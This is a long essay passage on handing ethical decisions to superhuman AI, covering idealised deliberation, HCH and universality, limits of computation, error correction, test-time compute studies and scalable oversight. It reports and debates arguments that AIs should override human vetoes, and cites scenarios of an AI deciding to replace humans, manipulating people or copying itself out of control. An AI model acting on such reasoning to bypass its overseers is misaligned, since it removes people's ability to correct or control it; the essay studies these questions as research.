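A totalist would choose X, which is worse than an empty world if the critical-level theory is true. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world built on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best world. He expects that if humans stay in charge, nobody will steer the world by moral values, and he guesses that such a world would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. These guesses explain why he doesn't think it is enough for AIs to advise people. He expects people would ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals much more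 seriously. The moral errors that remain are also likely to be the ones people least want to correct. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a rank amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, considers whether AIs could be this good at ethics. He points out that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people do it by reasoning and not by experiment, so an AI could make progress quickly. He accepts that this is an argument about speed, not accuracy. The reliance on reasoning may even count against accuracy because, as Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, ethics never provides empirical feedback. Patients' deaths in a trial would reveal that the AI was wrong about the sixty compounds, but there may never be comparable evidence that it was wrong about whether the new state of mind is good.

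A better argument for accuracy is that humans already seem to know things they can't check, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, already looking old. Evolution never selected people for philosophical knowledge, but some followed from the general ability to reason that they evolved. Developers could aim at philosophical skill much more directly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks AIs would likely at least get closer than humans do.

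### If there are no moral facts to find

These standards assume that there is an objective morality for the AI to find. Bostrom suggests that if the AI concludes there is none, it could switch to humanity's extrapolated volition or shut itself down. Haggstrom, who is inclined to think that no objective morality exists, also suggests a shutdown, or some other default that people have judged harmless. A shutdown is a safe response to confusion about ethics, but it doesn't help anyone decide about the cancer treatment.

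Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AI should act as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats in proportion to the views that humans would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats. A person-affecting view (roughly, that it matters to make people happy but not to create extra happy people) might get 30%, and critical-level theories the remaining 20%.

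A parliament handles disagreement better than a standard that needs one verdict, because people who still disagree after reflection fill different seats. But the AI can't allocate the seats without knowing what people would believe after ideal reflection, so the parliament still depends on the idealised human verdict. If someone's final view depends on the order in which she hears the arguments, there may be no fact about which seat she should fill.

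As alternatives to idealised human deliberation, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever people would have most reason to ask of it, or to take the "nicest" action. Both instructions depend on the AI interpreting the words as people meant them. To make that precise, he suggests looking at what people would choose if they were smarter, had more time and knew more of the relevant facts. He acknowledges that this returns to idealised deliberation.

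It may not matter whether AIs are told to do what is objectively good or what humans would want on reflection. According to Forethought's notes on an interview with Adelstein, he prefers the first but expects the two to converge eventually. In his first essay he argues that if something is objectively worth caring about, people's idealised selves would care about it, which gives their actual selves a reason to care too. Like Loeb, he uses the example of a poisoned drink.

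The poison example is less helpful than it looks, because the drinker already wants to live and the new fact only shows her how. Someone who learns that she ought to give up her galaxy for pleasure elsewhere has to change what she ultimately wants. A moral realist can say that reflection would change it, but this is a further claim about human reflection, and idealised deliberation was doubtful partly because it relied on that claim.

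### Choosing which AI to trust

Someone also has to decide when an AI is good enough at ethics to take over ethical decisions from people. If people could check its conclusions, they would hardly need to hand those decisions over. If they can't, they seem to need some other way to tell a wise AI from one that is merely persuasive.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people can tell that the philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, though few could have done it themselves. So human philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on, in what he calls an "escalating ladder". Like Christiano's chain of delegates, this depends on each step being reliable. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that an ideal follower of Kant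 may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, so this process could produce AIs that reason superbly but disagree completely. He would train several lines of AIs and trust them where they converge.

Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, was sceptical that AIs evaluating their successors would work as well as it needs to. Bostrom raises a related problem in *Superintelligence*, imagining unenhanced minds that review slightly enhanced ones before any further enhancement. The reviewers can validate their tests only on minds up to their own level, but they have to use those tests on more advanced minds. Smaller steps and longer tests would help, but a subtle flaw could still build up over many steps and become apparent only at the end.

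A second plan, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, relies much less on human graders. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers simple theories. The developers then see which AI does best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and ask that AI the questions whose answers they can't check.

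For the cancer treatment, they would find the AI that best predicts how patients respond and ask it whether the new state of mind is good. This seems a reasonable way to rule out AIs that reason badly in general. But if two AIs have identical prediction records, and one classes the state as a kind of joy and the other as a kind of numbness, the records give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning well may not be enough if ethics also requires the right starting intuitions, though he adds that a superintelligence would presumably lack some common human biases.

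A person who hands the decision over to an AI no longer has to understand the treatment. She has to judge the AI's credentials instead, which is easier in many cases because she can look at its record and at how it reasons. Judging them is hardest where the record provides the least evidence, including on questions about what is valuable.

### Objecting to a verdict that may be right

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, would not want to hand over control even to an AI that got ethics right. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes much of Bostrom's book, including the claim that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement. In a passage included in *Superintelligence 20*, he imagines an AI deciding, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are odious vermin and that it should replace them with a worthier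 species. He thinks people would be entitled to object and resist, however wise the decision was. He would feel safer with an AI that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

Bentham's Bulldog would probably object to Davis's preference for conventional morality, since the morality of 1700 accepted slavery. He compares fixing current values in place to the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. But Davis's preference is based on safety rather than truth. People know roughly what conventional morality forbids, and it clearly forbids exterminating them, whereas nobody knows what an AI would conclude after a very long period of reflection.

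Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and reflective AIs decide what happens in distant space. This would presumably satisfy many people who share Davis's worry, since few have firm views about other galaxies. But it doesn't help the cancer patient, because she is treated on Earth, where humans would still have to decide whether to accept something they don't understand.

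### Helping people while they make up their minds

In a discussion of how well researchers need to understand deliberation, Christiano suggests that an aligned AI needs only to be competent and to help people stay in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. It need not share the preferences they would have on reflection. This asks much less of the AI than his 2012 definition, which made the AI's goal depend directly on the outcome of the reflection.

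For the cancer treatment, such an AI would design the drugs, report honestly what it knows about the side effect, and leave the choice to people. They could approve the treatment now, offer it only to volunteers, or take fifty years to think about the new state of mind. The AI would still meet this standard if their views never settled or settled on the wrong answer. None of the four conditions would have to hold for the AI to count as aligned, although people would still want them to hold.

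A critic in the same discussion replied that an AI that can't work out what people would value on reflection is incompetent in at least one respect, and probably in others. He asked how anyone could justifiably trust its reasoning without a theory of good reasoning or evidence that its conclusions match those of people thinking in ideal conditions. Christiano answered that people can test competence, and that it seemed easier to him to show that a process isn't pursuing something bad than to show that it is correct.

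In his example, an engineer who is less capable than he is in every way designs a toaster while he watches, and he then checks that it makes toast. He has no philosophical theory of how engineers design toasters, and using this one will slightly change his life and so perhaps his later thinking. He is still happy to trust his future self who owns the toaster. He asked whether a relativity textbook by the same engineer would be any different.

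The critic said that people trust toasters and textbooks because they have a lot of experience with both, and none of it suggests that a textbook by another human permanently derails a reader's thinking. They have no such experience with superhuman AIs, and subtle mistakes in a textbook are more dangerous when other AIs could exploit them. This seems a strong reply, because Christiano's engineer is less capable than the person watching. With the cancer treatment, the less capable party is the one watching, and he might not notice anything tricky even if it happened in front of him.

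### Questions the AI can't pass back

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, defends a similar aim. He thinks developers should focus on AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and help civilisation deal with later problems, including philosophical ones, and that they don't need AIs they would trust to rule the universe. He thinks discussions too often treat alignment as guaranteeing a good future in advance, when people have only ever been able to take the next few steps well. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he adds that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

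An AI doesn't need a subtle philosophical theory to recognise that people would object if it killed them or copied itself out of their control. When it is unsure about something less serious, it can often ask them.

But Carlsmith thinks an AI can't always ask, and his main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI will be able to predict how people respond to almost anything it tells them. It may have to judge whether an extremely complicated interaction is manipulative without being able to explain the interaction to a human. There may also be no time to ask. And any explanation raises Velleman's problem of how to present the facts. The AI may know in advance that the patient will accept the treatment if the new state of mind is described as a deep calm, and refuse if it is described as a loss of urgency.

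An AI that only helps people decide therefore still needs a view about which influences they would accept. Carlsmith wants it to extend human concepts such as manipulation and honesty in ways people would endorse on reflection, even to cases they can't understand, which is very close to the original standard. He doubts that there is always an objectively correct way to do this, and allows that people might extend the concepts differently even after reflecting.

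This form of the original question is at least narrower, because the AI needs to know what people would think of its methods of informing them but not whether they should want the treatment. Carlsmith also thinks the AI's concept of honesty could differ slightly from the human one and still give the same result in the cases that matter. Where possible, he would leave the harder philosophical questions until safe AIs can help with them. But he worries that the problem of manipulation can't be left until then, because people could already be vulnerable to manipulation by the AIs that help with that research. The modest aim also assumes that people have time to reflect, which competition between AI developers might not allow.

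### Only actions that people can evaluate

A stricter rule would forbid an AI from doing anything that people can't evaluate. Bostrom lists human review of an AI's plans before they take effect as one of the basic design choices for a superintelligence. The stricter rule adds that a plan fails if the reviewers can't assess it. It is attractive because people never have to rely on what an imaginary, better-informed person would have said.

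How much people give up by following the rule depends on what they have to evaluate. If they must understand the AI's reasons, they have to reject the cancer treatment however well it works. That seems too strict, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieved pain. If people need to evaluate only the results, they can run a trial. Suppose 400 of 500 patients who receive the treatment are alive after five years, compared with 250 of 500 who receive the usual care. The difference is far too large to be luck, and the doctors can see this without understanding any of the sixty compounds.

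Even the looser version can do harm by delaying good actions. If 500,000 people a year develop this cancer and the treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, it saves 150,000 lives a year, so a six-year wait for the trial leads to 900,000 avoidable deaths. The numbers are invented, but any rule that makes people wait for evidence does this kind of harm when the AI was right. The trial also can't detect a harm that first appears after ten years. And some actions can't be tested in a trial at all, such as releasing something into the atmosphere that can't be removed, so the rule would permanently exclude even the good ones.

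The rule would also slow down ordinary work. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines being an AI that has to wait hours or days for each small piece of human feedback. An AI told to invent a fusion reactor would face choices such as whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. It could make these choices itself, but then people would no longer really control the project, or it could wait and be "super hamstrung". A developer who accepted these delays would probably fall behind one who didn't.

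The rule also needs somebody to recognise when people can't evaluate an action. Like the overloaded worker who reverts to a simpler version of a task, a reviewer may not notice that she is judging a simplified version of the choice. If her trial shows that more patients survive, she may conclude that she has evaluated the treatment, when she has evaluated only its effect on survival. The survivors can report that they are glad to be in the new state of mind, but the treatment might have made them glad of it whatever it was like. A cautious reviewer would then withhold the treatment, and patients it could have saved would die. That leaves open whether they would have preferred this to living in the new state of mind if they had understood it, a question the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

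## Whether more time can make up for less ability

A patient deciding about the cancer treatment would probably ask for more time. Christiano's argument assumes that enough time would let her find or build something that can understand the choice. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed suggests that extra time does almost nothing for some minds. Logicians have worked out fairly exactly what unlimited time can achieve in principle, and researchers have measured how well extra time makes up for less ability in AI systems, where they can vary the two separately.

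### Running a better mind by hand

As a reader of Bostrom's chapter pointed out, a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation by hand, so she could work through an AI's program and get the same output. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. Doing one per second for 2,000 hours a year, she would need about 28,000 years per word, but an arbitrarily long deliberation would allow that.

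An idealised human deliberator with unlimited time could compute anything an AI can. A superhuman AI has a better program and runs it faster. The extra time makes up for the difference in speed, but the human would still need the better program.

Even if a person had the AI's program and worked through it by hand, she wouldn't gain the AI's understanding, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't come to understand Chinese by following rules. After 28,000 years of arithmetic, she might learn that the AI's next word is "A", but she could have read that on its screen at the start.

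She also has to know which program to run, or else run them all. She can list every program from the shortest up and give each a share of her time, with larger shares for shorter programs, so that a program that never stops can't hold up the others. She then checks each answer a program produces. If a program L bits long finds the right answer in t steps, this search finds it in roughly 2^L × t steps. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 10^301 times as long as running the program alone, but the search takes no talent. Like reading every possible page of text, it helps only if she can tell right answers from wrong ones.

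### Answers that are right in the end

Suppose an AI proposes a control program for a dam, and the choice depends on whether the program will ever open all the gates at once. An idealised human deliberator can run the program by hand, and if the gates all open at step four million, she will see it happen. If they never do, she may find a proof that they won't. But predicting whether a program will ever do something like this is a version of the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no method answers that question for every program.

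Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* bear on what a human deliberator could do if she didn't have to know when she had finished. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) let a procedure change its answer any finite number of times and required only that the last answer be right. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) similarly counted a problem as solved "in the limit" if the guesses are all the same and correct after some finite point.

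The halting problem is easy to solve in this sense. She answers "never halts" while the program runs and switches permanently to "halts" if it stops. Her verdict V(n, s) therefore settles on the right answer for every program. If the program halts at step N, the verdict is "never halts" for every n below N and "halts" from then on; otherwise it is "never halts" throughout.

But if the program never halts, she may never find out that her verdict is final. Putnam notes that even after we reach the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". After a trillion steps, a program that will run forever can look just like one that will halt at the next step.

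Definitions such as Krueger's, on which a person wants whatever she finally decides, are therefore ambiguous. Her final decision could be the one she announces when she has finished, in which case she can't announce that the gates will stay shut unless she finds a proof. It could also be the view she would hold from some point onwards, which exists whether or not she can identify it. Christiano's 2012 definition requires an announcement, because the simulated person has to output a number. She would have to choose when to stop and accept some risk that another year of thought would have changed the number.

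Putnam also considered procedures that change their answer at most k times. For the halting problem k is 1, because the deliberator starts with "it doesn't halt" and switches to "it halts" only if she sees the program halt, so that second answer is final. With a larger k, the limit on changes lets her be sure of her answer only after she has made all k changes, which may never happen.

Even such a procedure cannot answer some questions. Putnam proved that it can answer a yes-or-no question exactly when both possible answers can be stated in the form "there is some number a such that every number b passes a certain test", where a computer can carry out the test. The halting problem meets this condition, but the question of whether a program halts on every possible input does not.

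Even with unlimited time to revise her answers, someone whose thinking a computer could simulate can't always settle on the right answer to whether a program halts for every number it is given. Suppose she could. Then we could write a program that takes a number n, simulates her thinking about this very program, and halts once she has answered "no" at n different stages. (Programmers have a standard way to let a program refer to its own code.) If she settles on "yes", she says "no" only finitely many times, so the program never halts when n is larger than that count, and "yes" is wrong. If she settles on "no", she says it at infinitely many stages, so the program halts for every n, and "no" is wrong.

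The same argument applies to an AI, since a computer can simulate that too. An AI therefore couldn't know better than she does on these questions, so they don't favour handing the decision over. But they show that a question can have a definite right answer that no amount of deliberation is sure to settle on.

Undecidable questions, such as whether a program will ever halt, may matter little for practical choices. If a dam will stand for 200 years, its program needs to run for only a limited number of steps, so an idealised deliberator could in principle run them all and be certain of the result. She can't do this for her own deliberation if it has no end. Whether she will ever change her mind again is a question of the same form as whether the program will ever halt.

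### Small errors over many steps

The argument so far assumes that the person with the pencil makes no errors. If she averages one error per 1,000 steps, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result, her chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is about 0.005%. Christiano's chain of unreliable hand-overs has the same problem.

She can fix most of this by spending more time on each step. Suppose three copies of her do every step independently and adopt the majority's result. If each copy errs with probability p, a step fails only when at least two of them err, which has probability

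3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three people work through each step independently and accept the majority answer, and each has a 0.001 chance of getting a step wrong, the majority will be wrong on about three steps in a million. The chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error then rises to about 97%. One person could do nearly as well by repeating each step on three different days, provided that a mistake on one day didn't make a mistake on the next more likely.

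But copies of one person have the same blind spots. Suppose that one in every hundred errors is shared by all of them. The vote is then unanimous and wrong about once in 100,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of avoiding every shared error is about 90.5%. Independent errors that the vote fails to correct lower the chance of getting every step right to about 88%. Using three thousand copies instead of three would raise that chance only to about 90.5%.

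Shared errors matter much more in longer arguments, as the table shows. It gives the chance of finishing an argument without an uncorrected error when p = 0.001.

| Steps | One person, one pass | Three independent copies | Seven independent copies | Any number of copies, 1% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97% | over 99.99% | at most 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 5% | over 99.99% | at most 0.005% |
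| 10,000,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 99.97% | practically zero |

In the last row, the long-chain case, seven independent checks of ten million steps would take about 580 years of work at a minute a step, and would almost certainly succeed. But if the checks share even one error in a hundred, no number of them is enough. She would have to reduce the shared errors, perhaps by having people with different training check the argument or by proving the same result in another way, but this would leave any blind spots that all humans have.

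*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs must be moved between pegs one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A model that errs on 1% of its moves should fail after about a hundred moves. The researchers split the task into the smallest possible steps, had several models vote on each step, and used warning signs in the outputs to reduce errors that the models shared. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. This is good evidence that more time can make up for unreliability. But a simple, well-known rule gives the correct move at every stage of the puzzle, so each model needed only enough ability for one easy step.

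### Knowing whatever a machine knows

Christiano's universality claim is roughly that people can divide any effective reasoning into steps they can take. In the Arbital essay, he used "universality" for what adults have and a four-year-old lacks. He tries to define it in a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*. Let A be a system that answers questions, such as HCH or a debate with a human judge, and let C be any computation, such as a trained neural network. A is universal if, for every C, a version of A with only a slightly larger budget than C's is at least as well informed as C.

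People can find out what A believes by asking it. They usually can't ask C, so Christiano counts every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it based on what it does. For example, if a chess program plays as though a certain line wins for Black, it "believes" that the line wins for Black. A has to do at least as well as C under all of these interpretations.

He defines "better informed" from the point of view of the person deciding whom to trust. Write 𝔼 for her expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's and 𝔼ᶜ for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

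𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)].

She goes by A's estimate even after learning C's. Suppose A puts the chance that a dam will fail at 2%, while C's behaviour implies 30%. If A dominates C, she should still put it at 2%, because A's estimate already takes account of the information behind C's. If C designed a computer with a hidden back door that would work, A's estimates would reflect that too. An overseer helped by a universal system would therefore come close to meeting DeepMind's condition that she understand all of the AI's reasons.

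This is a lot to ask, because C may use methods that nobody understands. Christiano gives the example of a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers, subject to constraints, and reads its prediction off one corner. Someone can give a kind of argument for why the table tends to be accurate, but he doubts that a universal reasoner could use it, because finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the method and "might be much harder". An understandable version of the argument may also be much longer than the method, and he doesn't expect every good method to have one.

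Christiano suggests that A could learn to trust such a method from its record instead. A can easily notice that the predictions in the corner have been right, but working out what the rest of the table means and whether to believe it is much harder. He hopes that A could search for an interpretation that explains both why the constraints hold and why the predictions succeed, though he calls this discussion "pretty speculative". He worries about opaque computations that "just work", but is more optimistic about minds that design other minds. If one program has good reasons to trust its successor, and A understands the first program, A can adopt those reasons.

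### Ramanujan's houses

In the forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tests the claim against the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for sudden insights he couldn't explain. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and others have since proved almost all of them.

In one story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a fraction with further fractions nested inside its denominator, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When his friend asked how he did it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He had then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

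An ordinary person can solve the puzzle with patience. The condition simplifies to n(n + 1)/2 = x², so she can try all 451 values of n and find that n = 288 and x = 204. With some algebra, she can also see where the continued fraction comes from. The condition is equivalent to (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1, which makes (2n + 1)/(2x) very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for the square root of 2 gives a series of approximations, and every second one (3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on) corresponds to a street. Her solution corresponds to 577/408, since 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408. It is much easier to follow this method than to think of it in the time it takes to hear the question.

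Zhu argues that if HCH is universal, it should know at least as much as an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. He agrees that people can verify Ramanujan's results by explicit verbal reasoning, but sees no reason why such reasoning should reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as he knows, no mathematician since Ramanujan has reasoned that way. He assumes that HCH would have to reproduce the intuitions to be universal, but says he may be wrong.

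More time can probably make up for less ability in Ramanujan's case, since universality requires only that a system's beliefs be as good as those of the system it has to match, however it reaches them. Trying every number in turn finds the right house without any insight, and a long enough search through possible proofs would reach every result of Ramanujan's that has one. Someone who knew that almost all of his 3,900 results had held up could also reasonably believe the next one before anyone proved it. Zhu's objection is much stronger as a point about the amount of computation needed. In the discussion under Zhu's post, Christiano says he is aiming for a system whose computing budget is some constant multiple of that of the system it has to match. A blind search through proofs is unlikely to stay within that budget, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proof and Ramanujan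 needed only a moment.

A commenter on Zhu's post objects to the amount of computation HCH would need, guessing that it would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, find out why it works, and then reason in the same way. That might require untangling opaque algorithms and developing new theory, such as a good account of how confident to be in unproved mathematical claims. The computation needed could grow faster than the prover's own, perhaps faster than any polynomial. Even if it grew only as the square of the prover's running time, understanding a prover that runs for a billion steps would take 10^18 steps, and ten times the prover's computation would cover one part in a hundred million of that. Ramanujan is an example here too, because he used his method constantly and never managed to explain it.

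A less demanding alternative, suggested in a reply in the same discussion, is for HCH to reject as problematic any computation it can't understand within its budget. An AI under this rule couldn't use a method that works if nobody has had time to find out why it works.

The need for more time is a problem for approximations of idealised deliberation, since a real overseer with AI helpers and a week to spend might have only a tiny fraction of the time she needs. The definition itself avoids this problem because it gives a person unlimited time, which is enough for any task that takes a finite amount. A method with no comprehensible explanation of any length would be a problem for the definition as well.

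### Less training, more search

These arguments give little idea of how much extra time makes up for a given lack of ability. Jones (2021) made an early measurement in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Training gives the network its ability to judge positions, and the size of the search before each move serves as the program's thinking time.

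On a 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the number of positions a program searched from 1 to 512. A program with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times the search to play equally well. If the same ratio held for each further tenfold cut in training, a program with a thousandth of the training would need about 3,400 (15³) times the search.

But the exchange rate holds only over a certain range. For each trained network, extra search improved play a lot at first, and then the improvement levelled off. The best programs also couldn't pull further ahead, because they already played about as well as anyone can on a board of that size.

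Jones found other signs that ability in Hex may be a lot like time. A program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The result would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number won. Perhaps a stronger player has simply tried more strategies, although Jones considers the match no more than a coincidence on the evidence he had. He also looked for sudden jumps in strength that might mark a key insight, but found that strength rose smoothly. This is weak evidence against a sharp threshold like the one that worried Christiano's reader, who was sure that a village fool would fall below it. Jones notes that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

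### Small language models with more time

A language model can spend more time on a question by writing out more reasoning or making several attempts. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the main ways of doing this under identical conditions. No single method was always best, but with the best method for each amount of computation, results for a given type of model kept improving as computation increased.

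With enough extra time, small models can sometimes catch up with much larger ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters made eight attempts at each task, and could match or beat a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model at a lower running cost. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model given extra thinking time with a model eight times its size. Small models gained the most from the extra time, often came close to the larger ones, and sometimes beat them. But extra thinking made the results worse on a test that mainly required seeing what was in a picture. That seems natural, since a person who has misread a blurred sign won't read it better by thinking about it for an hour.

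These comparisons make the small models look somewhat better than they are, because the large ones didn't get the same extra attempts. A small model may also be very well trained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who expect a model to make many attempts should build a small one and train it for much longer than usual. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so someone still has to pick out the right one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that small models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks, but that this depends on the task and on how the system searches for answers or verifies them.

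The harder the problem, the more extra attempts a less able model needs to match a more able one. According to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), success falls off exponentially as problems get larger, and models with more parameters can handle larger problems before it does. If a small model solves a problem of size d with probability e^(−d/20), and a larger model with probability e^(−d/40), then at size 100 they need about 150 and 12 attempts on average. At size 400, they need about 485 million and 22,000. The small model has gone from needing 12 times as many attempts to needing 22,000 times as many. These numbers are made up, but any exponential decline of this kind has the same effect. A deliberator with billions of years could make that many attempts, but an AI company could not.

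The same study found little sign that larger models in that family needed less writing to reach a solution. Their greater ability mainly let them solve harder problems.

More time can even do harm if a model lacks the skill it needs. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) studied models that had to work out the hidden weights in a linear regression from a few examples. They showed mathematically that longer reasoning reduces the number of examples a model needs, but can make the answers worse when the training data didn't cover the skills for the task well enough. Experiments with larger models supported the theory. Of these studies, this is probably the closest to the missing-concept case, though a gap in a model's training is much easier to fill than a gap in what human minds can conceive.

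Running the same model many times also has diminishing returns. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the research organisation Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on a set of difficult mathematics problems and concluded that another hundred tries would not yield many more solutions. It then pooled these runs with about ninety others, mostly by different models, and estimated that the share of problems solved across all of them would probably level off below 70%. This ceiling applied to the models of that time.

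### Open problems at different prices

Epoch AI has since tested models on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom selected them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on the website he runs. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

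A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the testers had to guess them, and Astra ended up with a larger budget than the rules allowed. Its unsuccessful attempts cost between $545 and $572, and the testers didn't count a third solution that cost $405. So at the same budget the newest model solved two problems that the others couldn't, and nearly doubling its budget gained it one more.

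The testers then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. In total it solved five of the conjectures for more than $220,000, whereas the original run had solved two for roughly $20,000. Astra solved those two on all ten attempts at them. It solved the other three on only some attempts, so more tries clearly helped there. Of the remaining 63 conjectures, Astra completed between two and five attempts at each of 56, and all 172 failed.

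Those failures don't rule out success with more attempts. If every attempt had a 10% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about one in 70 million. With a 1% chance, it would be about 18%, so a few hundred more attempts at each problem might well solve many of them. The testers also didn't give the other four models larger budgets, so nobody knows whether more money would have let them match Astra, or how much it would have taken. Some of the failures may also have little to do with finding the right idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

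By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Astra had therefore not solved at least 12 of the 17 in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI doesn't say how much computing power OpenAI used, so it isn't clear whether the proofs came from a more able system or from one that had much longer to think.

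### How a person differs from these systems

The experiments cover a tiny part of the range that matters for idealised deliberation. Jones increased the search by a factor of 512 at most, and the coding models made eight attempts, whereas Krueger's person has billions of years. The differences in ability are also modest. The weaker and stronger systems in each comparison mostly share a basic design, so a small model catching up with a larger one is only weak evidence that a human could catch up with a mind that forms concepts differently.

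A person with more time has an important advantage over these models, though. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works on a question, so it can add to its notes but doesn't become a better mathematician. Someone who spends ten years on a problem takes courses, fails, and comes back with skills she didn't have before. In terms of the Hex experiment, she gets more training as well as more search. The harm that Javanmard and colleagues found when a model lacks a skill may therefore be only temporary for her, if humans can learn that skill.

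She also has to decide what to work on. The models received the Erdős problems as exact statements. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas (the smaller results a proof depends on) is often much harder than proving them. A deliberator choosing between two societies of artificial minds starts with a vague question and must find the precise ones herself. Extra time gives her more chances to find them, but she may spend it all on questions that don't bear on the choice.

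Learning also depends on feedback. AlphaZero improved because every game had a clear result, and a mathematician improves partly because bad proofs fail when she tries to complete them. Carlsmith observed that ethics has no such test. She could therefore study the quality with no name for a million years without finding out whether she had become better at judging it.

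## Whether people can judge what they could not have worked out

A person might not need to find the right answer herself if somebody else could find it and she could check it. Suppose she wants two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,633. If she tries dividing by the primes in order, she succeeds at the 24th, which is 89. If a friend tells her the answer is 89 × 97, she can check it with one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but a phone can check a proposed pair almost immediately.

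Theorists describe the difference between solving a problem and checking an answer with two classes of problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists expect NP to be larger than P, though nobody has proved it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to training an AI to imitate people, and NP to training it on people's judgements of what it does. A person can pick up a block and have a robot imitate her. She can't show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but she can see whether it has done one.

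Many important choices can't be checked as easily as a multiplication. An AI can list the sixty compounds in its proposed cancer treatment, but the list doesn't show that the doses are safe together or that no better treatment exists. Before approving the treatment, a person would want to know that there is no good objection to it, but she can't check every possible objection herself.

### Letting an opponent look for the flaw

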